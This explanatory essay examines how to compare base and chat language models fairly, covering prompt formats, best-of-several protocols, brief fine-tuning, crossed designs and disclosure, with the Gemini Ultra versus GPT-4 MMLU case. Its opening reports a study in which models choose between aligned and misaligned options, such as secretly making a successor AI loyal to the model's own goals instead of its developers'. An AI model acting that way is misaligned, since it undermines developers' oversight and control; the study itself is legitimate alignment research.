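Tice and colleagues had more control over their models because they trained them from scratch. They wanted to know whether text about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI. They trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more models of the same size on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behave badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

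The test has 4,174 scenarios, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each has one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Tice and colleagues averaged the results over eight variants, which combined four wordings of the prompt with both orders of the options. They had also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in the base models' training so that these models would know the format.

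On the 2,671 scenarios from articles and podcasts, the base model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. After post-training, with a system prompt describing a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", the rate was 34%. It would be natural to read this as an 11-point improvement from post-training. But the prompts in the paper's appendices differ in several ways:

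- Every base prompt opens with "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)." The chat prompts leave this out, and the system prompt supplies the character instead.
- The base prompts end with "Answer:" and an opening bracket, so the next token should be a letter. The chat prompts have no such ending.
- One of the four chat wordings asks the model to choose the option that "most aligns with your preferences". No base wording mentions preferences.

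The system prompt is the most obvious difference, because it asks for good conduct and the base prompt does not. Tice and colleagues also tested the chat models with three other system prompts, including one with only instructions on how to answer and one that adds "You are an AI assistant." These are the rates of misaligned choices for all four kinds of training data:

| Training data | Base | Chat, instructions only | Chat, "AI assistant" | Chat, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
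|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

The closest match to the base prompt is the system prompt that describes an AI assistant without asking it to be good. With that prompt, the drop for the model trained on ordinary text is 3.7 points. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the drop could come from the choice of wordings. The drop is 9.8 points when the chat model gets only instructions on how to answer, and 11.2 when the system prompt asks for good behaviour. Tice and colleagues did not test the base models under either of these conditions, so the results don't show how much a similar change of prompt would have lowered the base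 models' rates.

The first row also shows that the character affects the chat model. Telling it that it was an AI assistant raised its rate of misaligned choices from 34.9% to 41.0%. The same words barely changed the rate for the model trained without most discussion of AI. This fits the idea that the first model had learned from its training data to associate AI systems with misbehaviour. But the description lowered the rate for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which was also trained on text about AI, from 44.1% to 29.6%.

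A base model's 45% is also hard to interpret by itself. With two options in both orders, a model that chooses at random scores 50%. If it guesses on a share g of the questions and picks the misaligned option at a rate m on the rest,

measured rate = 0.5 × g + m × (1 − g)

An invented model with m = 35% that guesses on two thirds of the questions scores 45%. If post-training stops the guessing and changes nothing else, the score falls to 35%, which looks like better conduct. Guessing makes a model look ignorant in a skill test, but here it makes a fairly well-behaved model look worse behaved than it is. On most of the base models' prompts, between 40% and 60% of answers went to the first option, so a strong preference for one position is not the main problem. That check would not detect random guessing.

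But unfamiliarity with the format is unlikely to cause much guessing. The base model trained on text about well-behaved AI had the same multiple-choice training as the one trained on ordinary text, and it chose the misaligned option only 9% of the time. If the model trained on ordinary text does guess, the more likely reason is that it hasn't learned a clear pattern for what an AI would do.

These problems affect only the comparison between base and chat models. Tice and colleagues' main finding, that documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate from 45% to 9%, comes from comparing base models with each other under the same eight prompts. The corresponding result after post-training, 34% against 9%, comes from comparing post-trained models with each other under the same system prompt. The documents described situations similar to those in the test, but the base model's rate also fell,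 from 40% to 6%, on 1,503 textbook scenarios for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents.

The effect of post-training on misaligned choices also varies across the table. With the "AI assistant" prompt, the rate of these choices fell by 24 points for the model that had read about badly behaved AI and rose by about 3 for the one that had read about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch between the safety data used for post-training and their scenarios. The data mostly covers misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information, while the scenarios are about AI systems that deceive or seek power.

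## Which comparison between a base and a chat model is fair?

Whether a comparison is fair depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. A company choosing a model for its product wants to know which one does better with the prompt the model will get in that product. A researcher studying post-training wants to know what the training changed, so everything else needs to stay the same. In the invented two-by-two example, the chat model leads or trails depending on which two scores the evaluator compares.

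Researchers have tried giving both models the same prompt, giving each its usual format, taking the best score over several protocols, training all the models briefly before the test, and testing every model under every protocol.

### The same prompt for both models

If both models receive exactly the same text, a difference in the text can't explain a difference in their scores. This comparison works best when the test is already a text to continue. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models, 21 of them chat models, on a task from child psychology. In one story, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. David comes back, and the passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the". The right continuation is "garage", because he didn't see the move. In other versions he is present, so the right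 continuation is "fridge". Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two places. There were 12 stories, each in 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages, and guessing would score 50%.

A base model needs no solved examples here because only a place is missing from the passage. There is also no written answer that an extractor could fail to find. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) recommends completion prompts for similar reasons and argues that chat models "can complete sentences equally well".

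Trott and colleagues deliberately kept the prompt identical for base and chat models, but acknowledged that this could put chat models at an unfair disadvantage. They therefore retested the 21 chat models, each in its own template, with the question "Where does David think the wine is?" and a reply that began "David thinks the wine is in the". Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, although the best models did not improve.

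This small bias hardly matters for the question Trott and colleagues asked, which was how much of human reasoning about beliefs a learner could pick up from text alone. People scored 82.7%, and no model in the main test scored above 74.5% with either prompt.

The choice of prompt matters more for a comparison of base and chat models. The average accuracy for all 41 models was 56.4%, so the 20 base models must have averaged about 53%. The chat models were therefore about 6 points ahead with the shared prompt and almost 9 points ahead with their own templates. Neither figure measures the effect of post-training, because the base models include the older Pythia family, which has no chat versions. When Trott and colleagues controlled for model size and the amount of training text, instruction tuning had no significant effect on accuracy. But that analysis used the shared prompt, which may lower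 chat models' accuracy.

The main objection to this design is that the same text can be a different task for each model. A passage without a template resembles the text a base model learned from much more than it resembles the conversations in post-training. A bare question in a chat template would instead favor the chat model. An unsuitable prompt can also lower a score by far more than the 2.6 points in this study, as it did for some of the chat models that Li and Ni tested with examples written into the user's message.

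A shared prompt therefore suits the narrow question of how post-training changed a model's response to one particular text. Broader conclusions require several shared prompts, including some that favour each kind of model.

### Each model in its usual format

The opposite approach is to give each kind of model the kind of prompt it needs. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gave all models the same general instructions, followed by a statement to complete for base models and a direct question for chat models, inside their chat template if they had one. It kept the prompts short and did not tailor them further to individual models.

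This comparison suits someone who has to pick one of the models and use it. If the chat model answers a plain question better than the base model does after five examples, that person doesn't need to know whether the lead comes from the training or the prompt. But the comparison can't show what post-training did, because the prompt changes along with the training.

A less obvious problem is that base models have no single usual format. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compared 120 base models with chat models from the same providers and tried 14 variants of its prompt. When the prompt ended in a JSON pattern for the model to fill in, base models put about 90% of their probability on the tokens that stood for a decision. With a looser ending, this share fell below 10%. An evaluator could defend either ending as a normal completion prompt, but only the first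 would give usable results.

Chat models have a default format in their template, but no default system prompt that all users keep. An evaluator who tests models "as people use them" therefore still has choices to make. This standard is also strange for base models, because few people ask a base model questions and rely on the answers. Its main users are developers who train it further and want to know what it could become.

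### The best of several protocols

An evaluator who can't tell which protocol suits a model can try several and report the highest score. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Second Run*, did this while training 801-30B-A3B, a base model with 30 billion parameters from the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the company Xinxu AI. They wanted to measure what the model could do, "rather than how well it adapts to a particular evaluation format". They define a protocol by its scoring method, the number of examples, the required form of the answer and the way a program matches the answer to the key. These are their protocols for tests other than programming:

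| Protocol | Solved examples | What the program scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard few-shot | five | the letter after "The answer is" |
| Worked solutions | three for BBH, four for MATH-500, eight for GSM8K | the final answer, in the form the examples show |
| Zero-shot, stated answer | none | the answer after the phrase the prompt asks for |
| Zero-shot, boxed answer | none | the answer in the box |
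| Likelihood scoring | none | the option with the highest probability, adjusted for length |

For programming tests, the choices include whether the prompt gives an instruction or only the start of a function, and whether the model or the prompt supplies the function's first line.

The best argument for this method comes from HumanEval, a set of programming problems. As training went on, the scores changed, and so did the ranking of the protocols. An evaluator who had fixed one protocol at the start could have mistaken a change in which prompt worked best for a change in programming skill.

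The method has a statistical cost, however. Suppose that a model's real accuracy is 60% under each of five protocols, so that none of them is better than the others. With 500 questions, the standard error of a score is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

The five scores will therefore differ by chance. If they are independent, the highest will be on average 1.16 standard errors, or about 2.5 points, above the true accuracy. The evaluator would then report an average of 62.5% for a model that gets 60% under any protocol. The expected overestimate is 1.2 points with two protocols and 3.4 with ten.

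The real figure is smaller because the protocols normally share the same questions. If the 500 questions happen to be easy for the model, all five scores rise together, and picking the highest adds nothing to that shared luck. The evaluator can select only the luck that differs between protocols. If the errors of any two protocols have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain becomes

1.16 × 2.2 × √(1 − ρ)

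With ρ = 0.75, the gain is about 1.3 points, half the figure for independent scores. It also shrinks when one protocol really is much better than the rest, since that protocol would score highest without any luck.

Averaging over benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the evaluator runs 13 benchmarks like the one above. Ordinary errors partly cancel, and the standard error of an average score falls to about 0.6 points. But the evaluator picks a lucky protocol on every benchmark, so the average is still inflated by 2.5 points. If only the base model gets this treatment, it gains 2.5 points on the chat model without being any better.

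The evaluator can remove the inflation by choosing the protocol on one set of questions and reporting the score on a held-out set, where the luck that affected the choice doesn't carry over. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) did this with four instruction-tuned models that had to recognise 19 human values in sentences. The study tried four zero-shot wordings and prompts with one to 20 examples, then ran only the best configuration for each model on the test set. If the first set is small, the evaluator may pick a slightly worse protocol, but this lowers the reported score a little rather than inflating it.

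Cai and colleagues describe no such separate set. This matters less when they follow one model through training, because the same selection inflates the scores of all its checkpoints by similar amounts. It is riskier when they compare different models, but they used the maximum for only one of the seven base models, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They explain that this model was poor at following instructions, so its results depended heavily on the prompt. For the other six, they used one fixed protocol per benchmark, with no examples in the prompt on 11 of the 13 benchmarks.

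Even with this advantage, Gemma came last, averaging 55.7% against 73.1% for 801-30B-A3B, so selection can't have caused its low rank. But some of the other models might also have gained from a choice of prompts. Kimi-Linear, for instance, scored 25.2% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, which is about what guessing would give.

Choosing the best protocol is a good way to measure what a model can do when the evaluator prompts it carefully. To compare base and chat models this way, the evaluator must give both the same number of attempts and include prompts that suit each. Nine completion prompts and one chat prompt would favour the base model even with a held-out set. The average may also combine scores from different protocols on different benchmarks, in which case no user would get that performance from a single setup.

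### The same brief training before the test

An evaluator can train all the models a little on the form of the test instead of looking for a prompt that suits each one. The reason to do so is that models called "base" may already differ in how much practice they have had with that form. Tice and colleagues deliberately put multiple-choice questions into their base models' training data. For 801-30B-A3B, question-and-answer pairs made up 10% of the data in the middle of training and 32% in a later stage, and the last stage included examples of following instructions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt raised this concern in a 2024 paper, *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence*.

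Cai and colleagues fine-tuned six base models on the same 6.33 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instruction following, without reinforcement learning. Four benchmarks appear in their results both before and after this training. These are the scores on two of them:

| Base model | MMLU-Pro, before | MMLU-Pro, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 801-30B-A3B | 68.38% | 80.00% | 92.80% | 95.75% |
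| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 67.01% | 82.13% | 87.72% | 95.98% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 69.13% | 79.22% | 91.36% | 95.98% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 59.26% | 76.58% | 90.14% | 94.62% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.15% | 77.40% | 82.79% | 95.60% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.55% | 72.62% | 68.46% | 93.78% |

After the training, the gap between the best and worst models fell from 26 points to 10 on MMLU-Pro and from 24 points to 2 on GSM8K. Qwen3-30B-A3B had trailed 801-30B-A3B by 23 points on MMLU-Pro and now trailed by less than 3. Part of the original gap probably came from how the models responded to a bare question. However, the scores after training were measured with different sampling settings and mostly longer limits, and all the models scored close to the maximum on GSM8K.

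The fine-tuning may also have taught the models mathematics and science, since it contained billions of tokens on both. After fine-tuning that includes following instructions, the model in the test is a lightly trained chat model rather than the base model. On four tests of programming and computer security tasks, the fine-tuned 801-30B-A3B averaged 58.4%, while the best of seven fully post-trained models from other developers averaged 50.2%. It had therefore learned more than where to put its answer, although part of the skill may come from its original training, which included records of agents solving programming tasks.

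The amount of training can also decide which model wins. In a separate experiment, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on data for one type of task and tested them repeatedly along the way. They found that scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of training:

score = b + k · log₁₀(N / N₀)

Here N is the number of training steps, N₀ is the number at the first test, b is the fitted score at that point and k is the gain from ten times as much training. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions, Qwen3-30B-A3B led 801-30B-A3B by 40.0% to 31.3% after 55 steps, but trailed by 46.3% to 48.7% after 3,485 steps. The curve has no natural point at which the models have learned the format but nothing else, so the evaluator has to choose where to stop, and stopping early would have changed which model scored higher.

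Soft-prompt tuning changes much less. *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan's post for the German company Aleph Alpha, describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method puts ten vectors before the prompt, in the same form as the model's internal representations of tokens, and trains only these vectors for about 80 steps. For a model with 7 billion parameters, they amount to 0.0006% of the parameters and take about a minute and a half to train. The training questions come from the benchmark's training set, and the scores from its test set.

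Erkan measured knowledge and format separately. On multiple-choice tests, Erkan counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right option the highest probability. On open questions, Erkan used a language model to check whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the response. During the tuning, accuracy by these measures stayed flat while the share of responses in the expected format rose to between 90% and 100%. That suggests the models learned little from the vectors except the format.

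However, the check on open questions may hide some learning. A base model that rambles through several answers gets credit if one is right, so its knowledge score before tuning may be too high. The comparison with ordinary prompts also looks unusually favourable to the new method. Erkan reports that base models scored near zero on most benchmarks even with three examples, while Jia and Mu measured 76% for a base model with three examples on GSM8K. The models and matching rules differ, but a stricter rule for the answer's format could explain much of the difference in scores. The post's charts are reconstructions meant to build intuition, so they are better evidence for the direction of the results than for their size.

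A base model with a soft prompt is fairly clearly still the base model, because its weights are unchanged and the vectors are a kind of prompt, although no person could have typed them. The method needs a training set for each benchmark and access to the model's internals, which rules out many commercial chat models.

Other methods train the model on the test questions themselves. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) describes one, test-time reinforcement learning, which withholds the answers from the model. It samples several responses to each question and treats the most common answer as correct when assigning the reward. The real answers are used only for the final score, so the key does not leak into training. But training changes the weights, so the result describes the base model plus a training method. The method may also reward the model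 for writing answers that a program can extract, because only those count in the vote.

Brief training suits a developer who has several base models and wants to know which one to build on, since the developer will train the chosen model anyway. It is less suitable for comparing a base model with its chat version. Both would need the same training, which would give the base model some of the post-training whose effect the evaluator wanted to measure. The problem is worse for tests of behaviour, because conversations in the training data could give the base model a character it did not have before.

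### Every model under every protocol

A crossed design tests each model under each protocol without changing the models. The evaluator can then see whether the chat model's lead depends on the prompt, as in the two-by-two example, instead of guessing how much of a difference comes from the format.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. It examines which concepts language models can convey to one another in words, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Models label texts by a written criterion, and their labels are compared with the consensus of a panel of 14 models. Each of about 1,270 criteria is then classified by whether agreement reaches a reference level, keeps rising, or levels off too low as models become more capable. The last group contains 65 criteria.

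All 14 models had been post-trained, which might have caused some of them to level off. To check this, Spangher and colleagues gave seven base models and their chat versions the same completion prompt. It contained six solved examples, in which each of three simple rules appeared once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". None of these rules was among the test criteria. The examples could therefore show the form of the answer without favouring one answer or demonstrating the judgement that the study was meant to measure. They conveyed the format well, since every base model gave at least 99% of its probability to "yes" or "no".

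Six of the seven chat models also had results from the original test in chat format, so their results with the completion prompt differ from their earlier ones only in format. The base models differ from the panel in both training and prompt format. Adding the base models' results to the analysis changed 319 verdicts, and adding the chat models' results with the completion prompt changed 430. A change of format alone therefore altered more verdicts than a change of format and training together. Without the figure of 430, a reader might easily have attributed the 319 changes to the base models' lack of post-training.

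Both numbers are fragile, partly because the Qwen2.5-32B pair accounts for most of the changes and would have altered 336 and 504 verdicts by itself. Several pairs also failed checks that Spangher and colleagues had set in advance, and the team calls the results descriptive. In one of these failures, Qwen2.5-14B, a chat model, scored higher than the 7B version on a general test of ability in chat format but lower with the completion prompt, so the format reversed the order of two models with the same kind of training.

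In the direct comparison under the completion prompt, the chat models agreed with the panel slightly more than the base models did. On a scale where 1 is roughly perfect agreement, the difference was 0.03 to 0.04 on the criteria where agreement reached the reference level or kept rising. It was 0.008 on the criteria where agreement levelled off, which could be due to chance. This counts against the idea that post-training causes the levelling off. But the comparison leaves out criteria for which a base model's labels were unusable, and these made up between 6% and 51% of the criteria, depending on the model.

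The design is also not fully crossed, because the base models never took the test in chat format. Spangher and colleagues say that base models cannot take a chat template, but one worked for a base model that Kissane and colleagues tested. An evaluator can usually test the missing combination, but if most of the replies are nonsense, the score reflects the prompt more than the model's skill. Without that combination, though, the chat models' small lead holds only for the completion prompt, and no one can calculate the interaction between model type and prompt format.

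The other objection is that a crossed design takes more runs, ten instead of two for two models under five protocols. It also produces a table of gaps between the models instead of one figure for the chat model's lead. The table is an advantage when the claim is that post-training caused a difference, because readers can see whether the claim holds when the prompt changes. Someone who only wants to choose a model for one known use can manage with fewer runs.

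| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| How did post-training change the response to a particular text? | The same prompt for both models |
| Which model works better in practice? | Each model in the format its users will give it |
| How much can each model do with a well-chosen prompt? | The best of several protocols, chosen on separate questions |
| Which base model is the better starting point for further training? | The same brief training for all models |
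| Does a difference come from post-training or from the protocol? | Every model under every protocol |

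## Why must a different protocol for some models be disclosed?

Suppose a paper reports 71.8% for a base model and 74.5% for its chat version in one "Accuracy" column, without saying that only the base model was given solved examples. Most readers will assume that both were tested in the same way and credit the 2.7-point lead to post-training. In the invented two-by-two example these scores come from, the chat model scored lower than the base model when both were given solved examples.

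The reader's conclusion depends on the unstated premise that both models were tested with the same protocol. If they weren't, the conclusion doesn't follow, and the reader couldn't tell from the table. A missing score or one below chance might make a reader suspicious, but a score of 71.8% looks the same whether or not the prompt included examples.

Even a reader who suspected a change couldn't correct for it. Examples and extractors affect different models by different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions, so there is no standard number of points to subtract when a base model was given examples. The evaluator has to disclose the change because only the evaluator has the missing information.

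### Before the test, after a pilot or after the results

Using a different protocol for some of the models compared is a protocol deviation, which is any departure from the planned or standard protocol. Psychology and medicine already have rules for reporting deviations. Many psychologists now preregister their studies by filing a plan before they collect or analyse data. In *Best Laid Plans*, Willroth and Atherton (2024) define a deviation as any discrepancy between that plan and what the researchers did. They ask researchers to list each deviation with its type, reason, timing and likely effect on how readers should interpret the findings.

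CONSORT 2025, the reporting guideline for clinical trials, requires authors to report important changes made after the trial began, with reasons. EQUATOR Network's *Changes to trial protocol*, which explains this item, adds that authors should say when each change occurred. Timing matters in both clinical trials and model comparisons because researchers who have seen more of the results have more opportunity to let them influence the choice of protocol.

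An evaluator may decide before running anything to give base models five examples and chat models none. The study's scores can't have influenced that decision, although scores from earlier work on the same public benchmark might have. But deciding in advance doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the training. A clinical trial would have the same problem if its designers planned from the start to give treated patients one questionnaire and untreated patients another. The evaluator's results are good evidence about two combinations of model and prompt, and readers need to know that the study compared those combinations.

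An evaluator may also have to change the protocol because of a pilot's results. In a hypothetical pilot with 50 questions, the extractor can read 20 of the base model's answers and 44 of the chat model's. The evaluator adds examples to the base model's prompt, which raises its extraction rate from 40% to 97%. The chat model's prompt is unchanged, so its rate stays at 88%. The reason for the change is sound, but only the model that failed badly got a better prompt. The chat model can now lose up to 12 points to unread answers and the base model only 3, so the change may have reversed the bias instead of removing it. The pilot also shows how the base model responds to a question without examples, which is a finding in itself.

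One of EQUATOR Network's examples suggests how to limit the influence of results at this stage. A trial's monitoring board noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, using a masked analysis that hid which treatment each patient received. The trial could not have reached a clear answer on deaths alone, so its steering committee added a second main outcome that counted hospital admissions as well as deaths. The overall death rate justified the change without showing which treatment was ahead. An evaluator can similarly check only whether the pilot answers are readable, without marking them, and keep the pilot questions out of the main test.

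Changes made after the main results carry the greatest risk, even if the evaluator is honest. Suppose that two models are equally accurate and the evaluator hopes the chat model will win. By chance it comes out ahead in half of such comparisons, and the evaluator publishes those results. When it comes out behind, the evaluator looks for a cause, decides that its prompt was unsuitable, and repeats the comparison with a different prompt and new questions. If the new prompt makes no real difference, the chat model wins half of these repeats too. The probability that the evaluator ends up reporting a lead for the chat model is

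1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

Looking harder for faults in disappointing results than in welcome ones is enough to bias the comparison. The evaluator in this example does this without ever choosing the higher of two scores, unlike someone who reports the best of several protocols. If the paper included the first comparison, readers would see one loss and one win.

Some late changes are still justified. If an extractor rejects every number with a comma, the evaluator should fix it, apply the fix to all the models and report the scores before and after. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* argues that a deviation can make a test more or less severe, and can also make its conclusions more valid. A severe test is one that a false claim would probably fail. Adding examples to the base model's prompt usually makes the test more severe for the claim that post-training improved a skill, since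 the base model becomes harder to beat. The same examples make the test easier to pass for the claim that the base model already had the skill.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) wrote in *Introducing Gemini* that the largest, Gemini Ultra, was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, scoring 90.0%. They mentioned a "new benchmark approach" that let the model think more carefully about difficult questions. Google's web page for Gemini showed the 90.0% next to the previous best, 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The page labelled GPT-4's score "5-shot", and a footnote said that the evaluations of earlier models used different prompting techniques.

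In the new approach, described in the technical report *Gemini* (2023), Ultra wrote 32 solutions to each question with step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought). If the share of solutions that agreed on an answer was above a threshold, that answer counted. Otherwise, the program ignored all 32 and used the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability without any reasoning. With a hypothetical threshold of 60%, answer B would count if 24 solutions (75%) agreed on it, but not if only 14 (44%) did. Google set the threshold separately for each model on a validation set.

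GPT-4's 86.4% was OpenAI's own figure, from a prompt with five solved examples. *Gemini* also gives enough other scores to compare the two models under similar protocols:

| Protocol | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As on Google's web page: 32 solutions with threshold for Ultra, five examples for GPT-4 | 90.0% | 86.4% | +3.6 |
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
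| Most probable answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |
| 32 solutions, no threshold | 85.0% | about 87.3% | −2.3 |
| 32 solutions with threshold | 90.0% | 87.3% | +2.7 |

Ultra leads in only one of the four matched comparisons, the one that uses Google's new method. That lead suggests that Ultra benefited more from the method than GPT-4 did, but it doesn't support a general claim that Ultra was better at MMLU. The claim that Ultra outperformed human experts also depends on the method, because the experts' estimated score was 89.8% and Ultra scored no higher than 85.0% without it.

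Readers could work this out because Google had published the matched scores. In *Gemini vs. GPT4*, a post on a Hugging Face forum, patrickvonplaten compared the models only on tests with comparable setups. Ultra was behind GPT-4 by 2.7 points on MMLU and 7.5 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and ahead by 0.3 on the mathematics test MATH and 0.5 on BIG-Bench Hard. From these figures, the post concluded that Ultra was "not really" better than GPT-4.

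Readers could not have calculated these gaps from 90.0% and 86.4% alone. Moving from five examples to 32 solutions with a threshold added 6.3 points to Ultra's score and 0.9 to GPT-4's. Even for a single model, researchers disagreed on whether a change in protocol raised or lowered the score. Google reported that Gemini Pro, a smaller model, improved from 71.8% with five examples to 79.1% with eight solutions and a threshold. Carnegie Mellon University researchers tested the same model for *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) and measured 64.1% with five examples but 60.6% with chain of thought, according to The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT, says study*. They counted missing answers as wrong, and Google's safety filters may have blocked some answers. The two teams may also have meant different procedures by "chain of thought".

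The labels in Google's results table also let a reader check the text around it. On GSM8K, *Gemini* gives Ultra's score as 94.4% and the previous best as 92%, "with the same prompting technique". But according to the table, Ultra's score came from a majority vote over 32 solutions, while GPT-4's 92.0% came from fine-tuning and a prompt with five examples. If the 92% in the text is GPT-4's score, the two scores did not come from the same technique.

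The table also marks Ultra's scores on a programming test and a translation test as coming from a post-trained model. The December 2023 version used the letters "IT" without explaining them, and a later version added a note. The MMLU scores have no such mark, so they probably come from the base model. If so, some of the matched comparisons in the table above are between a base model and a chat model, because the GPT-4 that Google tested through OpenAI's interface was a chat model.

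Google also disclosed a change that it could have used to its advantage. Ultra scored 87.8% on HellaSwag with ten examples, well below GPT-4's 95.3%. After a hundred more training steps on web text related to the test's training set, Ultra scored 96.0% to GPT-4's 92.3%, with one example each. *Gemini* describes this result in the text as a sign that training data can affect the benchmark, and lists only the 87.8% for Ultra in the table.

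### Common knowledge, code and cost

Disclosure is necessary even if everyone in the field knows that base models need examples, because a particular study may not have followed the usual practice. Stanford CRFM gave base and chat models the same examples, while the developers of 801-30B-A3B tested most of their base models mainly without any. A reader who assumed the usual practice would be wrong about both. Even a correct guess wouldn't reveal the number of examples, their place in the prompt or the extractor.

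Authors in other fields have also misjudged what readers need to know. Willroth and Atherton cite a review of 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. It found deviations in 25 of them, and nine of those 25 reported none. Some authors said they had considered the details irrelevant. The EQUATOR Network cites two studies from 2004 that compared clinical trials with their original protocols. The main outcome had changed in 62% of 102 trials and in 40% of another 48, and none of the 150 published reports mentioned a change. Changing an outcome is more serious than changing a prompt, but these authors also left readers to assume that nothing had changed.

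A paper should mention a different protocol in its text, even though others argue that such details belong in the code. A reader who has no reason to suspect a difference won't search a repository for one. Anyone who wants to repeat a test exactly does still need the code, since no paper can describe every space and stop sequence. Willroth and Atherton want authors to list deviations, preferably in the article itself, so that readers and reviewers don't have to compare documents. If there is no room, the article should at least summarise the deviations and point to the full list.

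Code is also a poor record of decisions. It may show that the base model got five examples, but not whether the evaluator chose them before the pilot or after a disappointing result. The evaluator may have deleted the code for the first attempt. Many companies don't publish their evaluation code, so the written report is the only source for their models.

A stronger objection is that disclosure takes too much work. A large evaluation can involve dozens of models and tests, and a full history of every prompt would be long and rarely read. But stating that two models had different prompts takes one sentence, and a label under each score takes a few characters. *Gemini* has such labels for nearly all the scores in a table of nine models and nine tests. Running the missing combinations of model and prompt takes more work, but that is a separate obligation from disclosure.

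Short labels, however, can be misread or leave out details. *Gemini* uses "CoT@32" for the method with 32 solutions and explains the label in a note below the table. *Google's Multimodal Challenger*, a news article on the announcement, took it to mean a prompt with 32 examples. Another label in the table, "variable shots", means only that the number of examples was not fixed. A label therefore needs a full description somewhere in the same document.

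The CONSORT guideline asks researchers to report important changes, while Willroth and Atherton's would include even a typing error in the plan if it changed the meaning. For comparisons of models, a reasonable minimum is to report every difference that applied to only some of the models, because any of these can change the gap between them. Correcting the spelling of a prompt that all models received matters much less.

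Authors may also worry that admitting a deviation will count against them. Willroth and Atherton asked 34 editors of psychology journals how a deviation would affect their view of a paper, from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). The average was 3.3 if the authors had reported and explained the deviation, and 1.3 if it came to light only during peer review. The researchers had invited 170 editors, and those who replied may care more about openness than the rest. Editors may also treat a paper differently from how they say they would in a survey. Still, the large difference between the averages suggests that hiding a deviation is riskier than admitting it.

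### An unmatched comparison remains unmatched

Readers can learn from a disclosure that a difference in scores may not come from training, but not how much of it does. The footnote on Google's web page was accurate and gave readers reason to distrust the 3.6-point lead, but they needed the matched scores in the technical report to see that the lead became a deficit with five examples. This is why Willroth and Atherton recommend reporting the results of the original plan alongside those of the changed one whenever possible. The equivalent for a base and a chat model is to run at least one protocol on both.

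Sometimes a disclosed difference doesn't undermine the conclusion because the direction of its effect on scores is known. For example, Gemma came last in the comparison with 801-30B-A3B even though its reported score was its best from several protocols, which can only have helped it. Solved examples can lower a score as well as raise it, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to them.

An evaluator may also be unable to get matched scores. The Decoder reported that a week after the Gemini announcement, Microsoft used an elaborate prompting method to raise GPT-4's MMLU score to 90.10%, just above Ultra's 90.04%. Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* pointed out that Microsoft had no access to Ultra and so couldn't know what Ultra would score with the same method. The two scores couldn't show which model was better, no matter how openly Microsoft described its prompts. An evaluator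 can still publish both numbers, but can claim only that one model with one protocol scored higher than another model with a different protocol.

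## What should a report say, and what do current standards require?

Several groups have published lists of what an evaluation report should contain. An evaluator who followed them fully would usually disclose that the models received different prompts, but as one detail among many, so the reader would still have to look up each model's settings and notice the difference.

### STREAM and the items that come closest

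*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for the reports that AI developers publish about their models. The standard is voluntary, and its first version covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. A reviewer can give a report one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

One criterion covers how the evaluator got the model to perform. For half a point, the report must briefly describe how the evaluator prompted the model and sampled its responses, along with any fine-tuning for the test. It must also state whether the model had tools or scaffolding (software around a model that helps it carry out a task). A full point requires much more detail, including how the evaluator designed the prompts, example prompts if possible, the sampling settings, and limits such as the maximum number of tokens. A report could therefore probably describe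 its prompts only as "few-shot" and still get half a point.

None of the 28 criteria covers differences in how an evaluator tested two models, but two cover similar cases. One requires evaluators to acknowledge and justify any departure from the testing or scoring method that a benchmark's designers recommend. The other requires a report that compares a model with people to disclose any important differences between the two tests, for instance if the people answered only questions in their own field. If the second rule also applied to comparisons between models, it would cover a test in which the base model received solved examples and the chat model did not.

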